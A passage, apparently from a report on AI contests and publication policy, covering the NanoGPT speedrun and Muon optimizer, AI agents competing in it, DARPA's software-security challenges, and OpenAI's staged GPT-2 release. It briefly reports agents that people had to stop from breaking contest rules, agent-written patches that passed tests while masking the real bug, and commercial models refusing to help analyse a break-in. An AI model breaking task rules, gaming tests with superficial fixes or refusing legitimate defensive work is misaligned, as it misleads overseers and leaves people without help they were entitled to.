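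A small change would meet much of the objection. Entrants could give their code to the organisers before scoring, under a binding agreement to publish it, and the organisers could test the winning programs for a few weeks before releasing them. Teams still couldn't back out after seeing their scores, which is the purpose of the present order. The organisers would need people qualified to judge the risk and a rule for what to do if a program failed the tests, including whether to pay its author. Other entrants would also get the code a few weeks later. That delay would matter little after the final deadline but more for the mid-contest awards, where teams are supposed to copy one another while there is still time to improve.

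## The NanoGPT speedrun and the Muon optimizer

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public leaderboard for training a small language model as fast as possible. Each record comes with the code that set it, so everyone else can start from the fastest program so far. Contestants are unpaid, whereas ARC Prize pays a few teams to publish halfway through its contest. An early speedrun record introduced Muon, a training method that companies have since used for some of the largest open-weight models.

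### From 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

In May 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and other volunteers had a program that trained a copy of the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips. Keller Jordan, another researcher, began speeding up the program and turned the effort into a contest.

Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), entrants must use eight H100s and an unchanged stream of web text to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on text it has not seen. They must repeat the run enough times to show, at the 1 per cent significance level, that the result was not due to chance. They may not switch on extra compiler settings, one of which had saved about three seconds of training but required 25 minutes of untimed preparation. They may change almost anything else.

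Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.28 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27.

There is no prize. Jordan promised only that record-holders could announce their results and "vacuum up all the clout", and offered to repost them.

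| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 min | Starting program |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | Better settings, newer way of encoding word order |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | Muon |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 min | Several updates to the network's design |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | FlexAttention, a new software feature |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 min | Several small changes |
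| March 2026 | 1.43 min | 77th record |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 sec | Hints from short word sequences |

By early 2025 contestants had cut the training time 15-fold and the amount of training text almost as much, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. Most of the gain therefore came from learning more from each token rather than processing tokens faster. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated that the number of calculations each record needed fell roughly in proportion to the time. This makes the records more useful to outsiders, because methods that only make better use of eight particular chips do little for anyone with different equipment.

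Most of the ideas came from outside the speedrun. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the first 77 records, which 36 people contributed. METR (2026) found that ideas taken straight from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adaptations of known ideas by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun by a factor of 1.6, which multiply to roughly the overall speedup of 31. For example, adopting FlexAttention, a newly released feature of a standard library, cut the record time by 30 per cent. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. Muon's first record sped up training by a factor of 1.26, about as much as all the other inventions combined.

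*N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes how a single contestant cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by looking up short sequences of tokens, called n-grams, and giving the model hints from them. Proportionally, this was a larger cut than all the other records since the start of 2025 combined. The method may help large models much less, because they have time to learn common phrases that a model trained for a few seconds needs hints about.

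### How Muon works

A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. During training, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and calculates the gradient, which is, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An optimizer is a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights.

A single batch gives a noisy gradient, so most optimizers use momentum, a running total of recent gradients in which older ones gradually fade. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a technical article on speeding up Muon, writes Muon's rule as:

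M*ₖ* = μM*ₖ₋₁* + G*ₖ*

W*ₖ₊₁* = W*ₖ* − η × polar(M*ₖ*)

G is the gradient, M the momentum matrix and W the weights. The number μ controls how slowly old gradients fade, and η sets the step size. Without "polar", this would be ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Muon works on the whole matrix at once, while AdamW, for years the standard optimizer for language models, adjusts the step for each weight separately, according to the size of that weight's recent gradients.

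Any matrix M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts in each direction. The matrix polar(M) is UVᵀ, which keeps the same directions but sets every singular value to 1.

Take a momentum matrix with only two rows and columns:

```
3    0
0    0.1
```

Its singular values are 3 and 0.1, so an ordinary step would change the top-left weight 30 times as much as the bottom-right one. Muon is designed to replace both values with 1, so that the two weights change equally.

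A mathematical argument supports this. If we subtract an update with *a* in the top left and *b* in the bottom right, the loss falls by about 3*a* + 0.1*b*. If we only require that the update's strength not exceed 1 in any direction, the loss falls most when *a* and *b* are both 1, which is Muon's step. If we instead limit the combined size of all the changes, nearly the whole step should go into *a*, as in ordinary gradient descent. We need experiments to find out which limit suits a language model.

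Calculating U and V exactly at every step would take too long. Muon therefore approximates UVᵀ by Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication, something graphics chips do very fast. (The name Muon comes from "momentum orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz".) It first divides the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1. Then it applies this formula five times:

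X → 3.4445X − 4.7750XXᵀX + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X

When we multiply these matrices out, the inner U's and V's cancel, so XXᵀX is simply UΣ³Vᵀ. The formula therefore leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value *x* to 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵. In the example, the divisor is √(3² + 0.1²), or about 3.002, and the two values develop like this:

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
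| After dividing | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Round 1 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Round 2 | 1.11 | 0.39 |
| Round 3 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
| Round 4 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Round 5 | 0.70 | 1.13 |

One value started 30 times as large as the other, and they finished within a factor of 1.6. Even with more rounds, they would never settle at exactly 1. Jordan chose coefficients that more than triple a tiny value in each round, and found that the leftover variation hardly affected training. A more accurate substitute called Polar Express later cut the speedrun record by only 0.3 per cent, according to Brunborg's list.

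In the speedrun, models trained with Muon learned about 1.5 times as much from the same text. Muon also used less memory than Adam and added less than 2 per cent to the training time. It handles only the matrices inside the network, so contestants kept Adam for other parts, such as the table that turns tokens into numbers.

Muon drew on older work. In 1933, Günther Schulz published the iteration now called Newton-Schulz, and Shampoo, an optimizer from 2018, uses related mathematics. Jordan had worked out many of the details in an earlier speedrun on CIFAR-10 images. Jeremy Bernstein, who had written a paper about Shampoo with Laker Newhouse, sent Jordan a draft that suggested using Newton-Schulz, and shares the credit for the October record. Although the contest's code was open, Jordan received this crucial idea in a private message.

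### From eight chips to thousands

Within a week of Muon's first record, Jordan and another contestant had improved the optimizer and set a new record. The first large company to adopt Muon was Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. In February 2025, less than five months after the first record, it reported training language models with Muon. It had found that some weights kept growing during long training runs, so it added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

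In July 2025, nine months after the record, Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, trained with a version of Muon called MuonClip. Attention scores can become extremely large and destabilise training. MuonClip scales down the weights that produce these scores whenever the scores pass a threshold.

The developers of GLM, another Chinese series of open-weight models, used Muon for GLM-4.5 and later for GLM-5. According to *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the American start-up Essential AI found the optimizer especially good at training with large batches of text. That matters to big companies because large batches let them use more chips at once.

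Spreading Muon over many chips was harder. AdamW updates each weight separately, so a company can divide the weights among its chips however it likes, but Muon's Newton-Schulz step needs the whole matrix. NVIDIA has built Muon into Megatron Core, its open-source library for training large models, and by default gives each chip whole layers to update. For matrices too big for that, the library offers three options. Each chip can collect all the pieces and do the full calculation itself, or the chips can share the calculation and exchange results in every round, or each chip can process only its own piece. The last option needs no communication but gives a different result from running Muon on the whole matrix.

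In NVIDIA's test of Kimi K2 on 256 chips, the rate of useful computation on the model was about 2 per cent lower with Muon than with AdamW, but the slowdown depends heavily on the set-up. *Gram Newton-Schulz* puts the share of training time spent on Muon's Newton-Schulz iteration at 2 to 17 per cent, and reduces it by doing most of the computation on the smaller square matrix XXᵀ. For a matrix four times as wide as it is tall, this takes 68 per cent fewer operations than a typical version of the iteration. The first attempt failed because rounding errors grew until the output was full of infinities. Recalculating XXᵀ partway through fixed this, and the finished method runs the iteration in a little over half the time.

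Smaller users have benefited too. Karpathy has added many of the speedrun's improvements to nanochat, a free program for training small chatbots. In January 2026 he used it to train a model for about $73 that was better than the largest 2019 version of GPT-2, which had cost about $43,000 to train.

### AlgoPerf and the alternative to Muon

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a rival contest for faster training methods called AlgoPerf, and offered $50,000 in prize money for its first round. An entry has to work on eight different tasks, including translation and image recognition, so winning is better evidence that an optimizer is generally useful than a speedrun record is. But testing on so many tasks is slow and expensive. MLCommons announced one set of winners in August 2024, while speedrunners set 18 records in the 15 weeks from Muon's debut.

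One of AlgoPerf's two winners was a version of Shampoo from a team at Meta, which trained models about 28 per cent faster than the baseline. Shampoo is closely related to Muon, and this win came two months before Muon appeared. Together with Bernstein and Newhouse's paper, it suggests that somebody would have developed something like Muon within a year or two anyway. The speedrun probably led to Muon sooner, and it certainly made the result easy to believe, because anyone who could rent eight chips could check it in half an hour. Jordan didn't write a conventional paper about Muon, and has said that only speedruns are convincing evidence that an optimizer works.

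### AI agents as contestants

By March 2026, four speedrun records were credited to an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four improvements to be fairly shallow, like most recent human ones. One agent, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months without any contestant noticing. METR could not tell how closely people had guided the agents or how many failed attempts came before each record.

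The contest's past records are now also used to evaluate AI agents. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gives an agent the code for one record and tests whether it can reproduce the next, for 19 records. Models at the time struggled even with detailed hints.

A year later, AI agents were setting records. The AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents for about two weeks on the speedrun's optimizer track, where contestants can change only the optimizer, its schedule, the starting weights and a few related settings. The winner reaches the target in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

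The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining methods, but they depended on other contestants for ideas. Opus's winning program was based on Contra-Muon, a variant that a contestant had recently posted. Opus found this variant only because Prime Intellect restarted the agent after it had stopped working, which made it check the public code again. In a separate trial where Prime Intellect accepted only new ideas, neither agent beat the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or fixating on one method.

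In August, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* described a larger comparison, with 153 runs by 18 models. This time the agents had no internet access. They started at 3,290 steps, while the best human entry had by then reached 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists the results, including these:

| Model | Steps | Share of the gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
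| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The ranking is approximate, because two runs by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, and Prime Intellect continued only the most promising runs. Even so, the gap between Fable 5 and most of the other models is too large to be noise.

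None of the models invented a fundamentally new method. They mostly found the same ideas, but the stronger models tested them more carefully, repeating borderline tests and going back to rejected ideas when the rest of the program had changed. Weaker models rejected an idea after one bad run, or after a crash caused by their own mistake. Kimi K3 worked out new Newton-Schulz coefficients that brought the singular values within 2 per cent of 1, then dropped them because the trained model was slightly worse. Jordan had reached the same conclusion about accuracy two years earlier.

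Agents may still be an expensive way to make progress. METR (2026) interviewed two prolific contestants and estimated in July that each 1 per cent improvement in the main speedrun takes about 16 hours of human work, worth roughly $2,500. It then estimated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would have achieved the same improvement. The horizons ranged from zero to $3,000. At METR's rate, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2 per cent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made modest gains.

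METR chose the speedrun partly because its progress had been regular, but Brunborg's record has since broken that pattern. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement, cutting the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds would have cost about $440,000. A single unusual idea can be worth more than a hundred ordinary improvements, so the average cost is a poor guide to what people or agents might find next. Companies have also released stronger models since METR's test.

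### The argument over publishing

In autumn 2025 one of the most successful speedrunners posted a guide to the contest's recent improvements on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about the dangers of advanced AI. The record time had fallen by 20 per cent in three months, and many of the methods appeared only in the contest's code. Some readers objected that the guide was open capability research, which the forum should not help to advance even slightly. One argued that explaining the methods well made things worse because more people could use them. Another had avoided posting such ideas for years, reasoning that if everyone did the same, AI would advance only when people had good reason to want it to.

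The speedrunner replied that the improvements were simple, the work of someone with a job outside AI and six months of spare-time study, and that the leading laboratories were surely far ahead. The speedrunner compared worrying about the improvements to worrying that a school chemistry class would lead to nuclear weapons. A third reader thought biology was a better comparison, because a talented amateur in that field might stumble on something new and dangerous. That reader considered the speedrun harmless so far, but advised contestants to watch for results that a leading laboratory might want.

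Muon was such a result. Moonshot, which makes some of the best open-weight models, adopted it from the speedrun for its most important product, so at least one leading developer was not far ahead of the speedrun. Closed laboratories may have had something similar in 2024, but they rarely disclose their optimizers, so the speedrunner's claim about them is a guess. The developers who benefited most could train a huge model with Muon but had not invented it, which put them in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone".

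The objection to publishing even trivial improvements is weaker. In METR's classification, imported and adapted ideas account for a factor of about 20 out of the total gain of 31. The imported ideas were already public, so a well-funded laboratory learns very little when they are reposted. METR counted only one of the 77 records, Muon, as a breakthrough. But the case for caution depends on rare results like Muon, and a contestant who correctly judges 76 records to be unimportant can still misjudge the important one.

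Muon makes training cheaper for everyone and has no special use for attackers, who would still need a great many chips to train a dangerous model from scratch. Its clearest effect is that companies publishing open weights can train more capable models on the same budget. This may shorten Toner's "adaptation buffer" for defenders, though nobody has measured by how much.

The speedrun's rules cover data, accuracy and compiler settings, but not safety. Delaying publication would be difficult, because contestants earn their only reward, recognition, by publishing, and their rivals need the code to set the next record. The organisers would also have to recognise an important result early. In its first week, Muon was a way to train one small model 21 per cent faster. About two weeks later, Jordan tested the speedrun's methods on a model 12 times as large and matched GPT-2's performance on a standard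 test for $233 instead of $576. That was a good sign that the methods would work at larger scales, but Muon was public by then.

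## DARPA's contests in automated software security

A program that finds flaws in other people's software is especially useful to attackers, unlike Muon. Maintainers and intruders both begin by finding a flaw and proving that it is real. The maintainer then writes a patch (a change that removes the flaw), while the intruder uses the flaw to break in. Even a published patch gives intruders some help, since it shows where the flaw was and many computers will not have installed it yet.

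DARPA has run two contests for programs that find and repair software flaws. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, self-funded teams could keep their programs secret, and the programs worked on software that nobody used outside the contest. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, the programs searched widely used open-source software, and all seven finalists agreed to publish their systems.

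### Seven machines in Las Vegas

DARPA announced the Cyber Grand Challenge in October 2013. Mike Walker, who ran it, hoped it would do for computer security what he believed the agency's vehicle races had done for driverless cars. At the time, experts found and repaired most flaws by hand. DARPA (2016) gave the example of Heartbleed, a flaw that exposed about half a million secure internet servers and went undiscovered for nearly two and a half years. Entrants had to build a "cyber reasoning system", which finds flaws, proves they exist and repairs them without human help.

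More than 100 American entrants registered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For almost ten hours, each machine defended its own copies of a set of programs and looked for flaws in its rivals' copies. DARPA (2014) had published a formula for scoring each program in each round:

score = availability × security × evaluation

Availability runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the program still works at close to its normal speed. Security is 2 if no rival proves a flaw in the machine's copy and 1 otherwise. Evaluation is 1 + *x*/(*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of machines and *x* is the number of rivals in whose copies the machine proves a flaw. In a final with seven machines, one that keeps its program running perfectly, resists every attack and proves flaws in the copies of three of its six rivals scores 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3.

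This formula gives attack and defence equal weight. A machine that defends perfectly but attacks no rivals scores 2, as does one that successfully attacks all six rivals but leaves its own copy of the program vulnerable. A patch that breaks the program scores nothing. Brumley (2018) explained in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that a machine could even do better by leaving a flaw unpatched if the patch would slow the program by more than 5 per cent.

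DARPA also gave every patched program to all the rival machines, which could look for weaknesses in the patch or copy it. This intermediate disclosure between machines continued for more than 95 rounds.

Brumley's company, ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize with a machine called Mayhem. Xandra, from the team TECHx, came second, and Mechanical Phish, from a group of hackers and doctoral students called Shellphish, came third. Mayhem then competed against human teams at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, and finished last of 15 teams, though it was ahead of some of them for two of the three days.

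### Was DECREE a safety measure?

The contest's programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built from Linux for the contest. System calls are the requests that a program can make of its operating system. Ordinary Linux has hundreds of them, but DECREE has only seven, according to *cb multios*, a later adaptation of the test programs.

DARPA's documents give two reasons for making the test programs incompatible with all other software. The first, given in answers it began publishing in November 2013, was that the machines would have to work everything out for themselves, because no existing knowledge about real software would apply. The second was safety, which was probably not the original purpose. DARPA raised it in June 2014, when it released DECREE and described it as "incompatible with any other software in the world" and as a safe environment for research. *The Past, Present,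 and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) adds that a simple operating system let teams concentrate on analysing programs.

DECREE made it safe to publish what the machines produced, because nobody depended on the test programs they attacked. DARPA promised to put the final's records in the public domain, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge* page still offers the programs, submissions and scores for free.

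DECREE did little to prevent the tools from being used on real software, and DARPA did not want it to. The rules described the problem as flaws in commercial software used by both the Defense Department and industry. DARPA chose ordinary Intel processors so that more people could take part, and it put types of error from a standard catalogue of real flaws into the test programs.

### From DECREE to real software

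Researchers had used Mayhem, the winning machine, on real software before the contest. In ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, an engineer at the company recalls that university researchers had used it to find 1,200 crashes in programs for Debian, a version of Linux. In a study of 37,391 Debian programs, Brumley's group found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each. For 250 of these, Mayhem also produced a working way to take control of the program, at $21 each.

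After the contest, the company found a flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. It then tested objdump, a program-inspection tool that others had already searched heavily for flaws, and found more than ten in about 60 hours on a single workstation.

Trail of Bits, a New York security company, had to do more work to use its bug-finder, Cyberdyne, on Linux programs. Its team did not reach the final, but one of the finalists used Cyberdyne. Although it could reuse most of the tool, the company decided it would be quicker to adapt the programs to DECREE than to adapt the tool to Linux. Its engineers had to imitate the parts of Linux that DECREE lacked, change how each program was built, and write small programs called drivers to feed it input. The method required source code, so it did not work on closed-source software.

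In August 2016, the month of the final, Cyberdyne checked zlib, a compression library used in almost every internet-connected device. Trail of Bits' *Automated Code Audit’s First Customer* (2016) reports that the Mozilla Foundation's fund for open-source security paid a fifth of the company's usual price, and that Cyberdyne and a partner's verification software found more vulnerabilities than a human audit would have for the money. In a fuller account two years later, Goodman and Dinaburg explain that Cyberdyne found no memory errors in the functions it tested, and that the partner's software found the potential problems. The audit shows that a company could put its contest tool to paid use within weeks, but only with experts to prepare each program.

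Outsiders faced more difficulty. Shellphish published Mechanical Phish but admitted in its *Development setup* notes that the system "might not install without extreme effort". Documentation was missing, and the group's doctoral students had little time to help. In the final, the machine tried to exploit only 15 of the 40 potentially exploitable crashes it had found, because of scheduling faults.

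DARPA claimed no rights in the software of self-funded teams and did not plan to publish the finalists' technical papers. The machines' methods therefore spread mostly through companies and people. The Pentagon bought Mayhem's technology under a seven-figure contract more than a year after the final, according to CyberScoop's *The tech behind the DARPA Grand Challenge winner will now be used*. GrammaTech's *Cybersecurity Automation for DevSecOps Pipelines* page advertises Proteus as the second-place system. Walker moved to Microsoft, where he worked on a free platform for software developers to find flaws.

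Brumley set aside Mayhem's offensive features because he thought defence mattered more, according to Packet Storm's *This Bot Hunts Software Bugs For The Pentagon*. The company also chose the American contract over offers from China and Israel. Those decisions probably did more to limit misuse of Mayhem than DECREE did.

Mayhem would have existed without the contest, since Brumley's university had been working on the problem for more than ten years. But the contest changed how teams combined two methods. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes. Symbolic execution works out mathematically what input would reach a given part of a program. Supporters of each method had been sceptical of the other, but ForAllSecure and other teams found during the contest that the two worked much better together.

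### Planting flaws in real programs

The AI Cyber Challenge began in 2023, after language models had made a second contest attractive. DARPA ran it with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied credits and advice. Seven of 42 teams advanced from the semifinal in August 2024. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the contest's own records and the finalists' code. Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

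The final lasted about 143 hours. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and had to run without human help. The organisers took real projects in the programming languages C and Java, such as the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted 63 flaws in their own copies, not in the public versions. They modelled most of these on old flaws but wrote them from scratch, so that the language models could not just reproduce answers from their training data.

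A system could be assigned a whole project to search or just a recent change to it. It also had to assess whether warnings from other tools were correct, and to combine everything it had found about a flaw into a single report. Developers do all these jobs when they maintain software.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that proves a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Working patch | 3 to 6 |
| Judgement on another tool's warning | 0.5 to 1 |
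| Report linking these together | −7 to 7 |

A system got 2 points for proving a flaw immediately and 6 more for patching it immediately. DARPA (2025) described patching as having three times the weight of finding. Late submissions earned as little as half the points, and a system lost part of its score if many of its submissions were wrong.

The 2025 rules also required less attacking skill than those of 2016. In the earlier final, a machine had to prove that it could control a rival's program in a specific way or read a secret value from its memory. In 2025, systems did not attack one another and only had to make a program crash or misbehave, so a team could win without building anything that turned a crash into a break-in.

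### How the finalists did

| Team | Points for finding | Points for patching | Final score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 | |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 | |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 | |
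| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 | |

Team 42-b3yond-6ug's result shows how much the scoring favoured defence. The team earned the second-highest score for finding flaws but finished sixth because a fault in its software stopped most of its patches from counting.

In the final, the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Early news reports gave 77 and 61 per cent because DARPA had first counted 70 planted flaws. In the semifinal, the systems had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent.

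DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task and compares this with the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. The comparison favours the machines, because many tasks will have produced no new flaw. A task must also be smaller than a project. Team Atlanta alone used 87 per cent of its computing budget and 59 per cent of its model credit, or roughly $103,000 in total. Even if that sum had covered all seven teams' work on all 53 projects in the final, it would come to $279 for each team's work on each project.

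### Reliability beat cleverness

Zhang and colleagues concluded that stability and accuracy decided the contest. Trail of Bits' system stopped working after the third of seven phases and Theori's after the fourth, while Team Atlanta's kept scoring to the end. Theori would have come second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points, so wrong submissions cost it $1.5 million.

Many of the problems were not very hard. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the planted flaws under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63. They then gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, a proof of each flaw, and it correctly patched 33. A system that had applied these basic methods reliably throughout the final would have finished in the top three. But the finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues credit most of these to language models, which could read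 the code and work out what kind of input it expected.

Patches were the weakest part. Of 53 Claude Code patches that passed every automatic test, experts found 20 to be wrong after reading them. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, for example, the agent might limit the number of repetitions instead of correcting the mistake that caused the loop. Team Atlanta's patches were right 84 per cent of the time and Theori's only 32 per cent. Maintainers still have to read every such patch, and those who volunteer in their spare time may not be able to keep up.

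### Publishing the systems, reporting the flaws first

All seven finalists had agreed to final disclosure, meaning they would publish their systems under open-source licences after the contest ended. Four released their working code on 8 August 2025, the day DARPA announced the results, and the others followed. AI Cyber Challenge's *Open Source Archive* now links to the code of all seven, along with the contest's test projects and scoring software.

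Because the contest used real projects, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. These are known as zero-days because the maintainers have had no time to fix them. Zero-days counted towards the score, but DARPA required the organisers to report them privately to the maintainers before making them public, following the Linux Foundation's guidelines. In the semifinal, a system found one in SQLite, a database engine used in billions of devices, and its team reported it this way.

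DARPA announced 18 zero-days from the final and 11 patches for them. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reported that all the patches were for flaws in Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days in ten projects, with patches for 12. Kudu Dynamics, a contractor on the contest, coordinated the vulnerability reports with two open-source security organisations.

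The flaws were disclosed in stages but the tools were not, and maintainers were still receiving reports on the day the first four systems came out. Anyone with enough money for computing could have run those systems on the same projects and perhaps found the same flaws. DARPA could have avoided this by holding back the code until the maintainers had fixed the flaws. A delay of two or three months would have done defenders little harm, since few of them were ready to use the systems.

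### From contest code to everyday use

DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for teams that built their technology into software for critical infrastructure. The three winning teams told reporters that they would spend most of their prize money on further development or look for ways to sell their systems. Prize money can thus pay for adoption as well as invention, though most contests make no provision for adoption.

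Six months after the final, adoption still faced practical obstacles. Zhang and colleagues point out that the systems ran on large cloud clusters, while a volunteer maintainer needs something cheap that runs on one machine. Projects also have to arrange access to language models and decide who checks the patches. A follow-up effort, OSS-CRS, has begun to give the systems a common interface so that a project could use several of them together. Within six months of the final, Zhang and colleagues, who are close to the winning team, Team Atlanta, had used parts of its system through OSS-CRS in their tests on the planted flaws.

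Misuse of the finalists' code would be harder to trace than its adoption, because a flaw does not show how it was found and an intruder has no reason to name the tool. The number of known attacks that used the code would therefore be a poor measure of the harm it had done.

### General AI models catch up

General AI models now write test drivers, which the AI Cyber Challenge's organisers supplied to entrants for every scored project. In July 2026, Trail of Bits and OpenAI started a project that uses GPT-5.5-Cyber to check more than 30 open-source projects. Aviatrix, a security company, reports that the model built a complete set of test drivers for zlib in one day, a job that normally takes experts weeks, and that the tests exposed several flaws. Trail of Bits had written its zlib drivers by hand in 2016.

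Aviatrix's account is second-hand and does not show how serious the flaws were. The 2016 audit tested an older version of zlib and only some of its functions. Still, writing drivers was one of the jobs Cyberdyne could not do for Goodman and Dinaburg, and the model did it without help.

The finalists' systems will also have improved as the models did. Most of their reasoning came from commercial models, and five of the seven teams used software that makes it easy to switch between suppliers' models. Only one team used an open model that it had trained itself. A maintainer or an attacker who downloads a system today can connect it to a far better model than its creators had.

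This dependence gives AI companies some control over how the published code is used, because they can refuse requests that look like preparation for an attack. The control is weak because users can switch to an open-weight model. Refusals can also hinder defenders, as when commercial models refused to analyse evidence from a break-in at Hugging Face.

Without the AI Cyber Challenge, companies would probably have built similar systems around their models within a year or so. Claude Code had no special training in security, but with a model from February 2025 it could already patch half of the planted flaws. The contest was more distinctive in making teams work on repairs, which attackers do not need, and in publishing the results.

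### Quick patches, slow hospitals

DARPA's argument for openness is that attackers are already using AI and that defenders have too few experts. Stephen Winchell, the agency's director, said that publishing the systems would give defenders "a much-needed edge". Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning also supports openness here, because people can patch software flaws.

This code makes the most difference to groups that lack the experts to build such a system but can pay for the computing to run one. These could include criminals as well as companies that want to check their own products. Volunteers who maintain small but widely used libraries perhaps need such a system most, but they have the least money to run one.

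The argument for openness is weakest where flaws take a long time to patch. In the final, systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. But Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of the US Department of Health and Human Services, said at the prize ceremony that health care can take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. Hospitals cannot easily switch off their equipment, and much of it is old and specialised.

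The number of known but unpatched flaws in an organisation's software is roughly the number discovered each year multiplied by the time, in years, that the organisation takes to install a patch. If people discover 100 flaws a year in a hospital's software and the hospital takes 491 days to patch each one, about 135 are unpatched at any time. A company that takes 75 days to patch the same software has about 21. If better tools double the rate of discovery, the hospital has about 270 unpatched flaws and the company about 41.

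Those flaws existed before anyone announced them, and attackers may have been using some of them in secret, as could have happened with Heartbleed. Publishing a flaw lets organisations patch it, but also makes it available to many more attackers than the few skilled ones who could use it while it was secret. An organisation that installs patches within days clearly benefits, but a hospital that takes longer may not.

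Keeping the finalists' systems secret would not have solved this problem, since general AI models can also find flaws. DARPA rewarded systems for writing a patch quickly without breaking the program, but neither contest rewarded anyone for safely installing a patch on a machine that a hospital cannot turn off. The problem suggests that a sponsor's next prize would do the most good by rewarding that step.

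## Contests and benchmarks that restrict what is released

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge reported software flaws in stages, but the finalists published their tools all at once. OpenAI had introduced staged disclosure to AI in 2019 with the gradual release of GPT-2, though that model did not come from a contest. OpenAI then worked on publication rules with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, which later advised a deepfake detection contest.

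### GPT-2 in four steps

| 2019 | Model size (parameters) | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper on GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four sizes, a simple detector, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | Report on the model's social effects |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

OpenAI looked for misuse of the smaller GPT-2 models before releasing a larger one. It also gave four research groups early access to the larger models (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Under its standard contract, a group could not pass the model on or use it commercially, and had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds. One group, at the Middlebury Institute, trained GPT-2 on the writings of four extremist movements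 to see whether it could produce their propaganda. Another, at Cornell University, found that increasing model size brought smaller and smaller gains in how well the text passed as human, which weakened the case for holding back the largest model.

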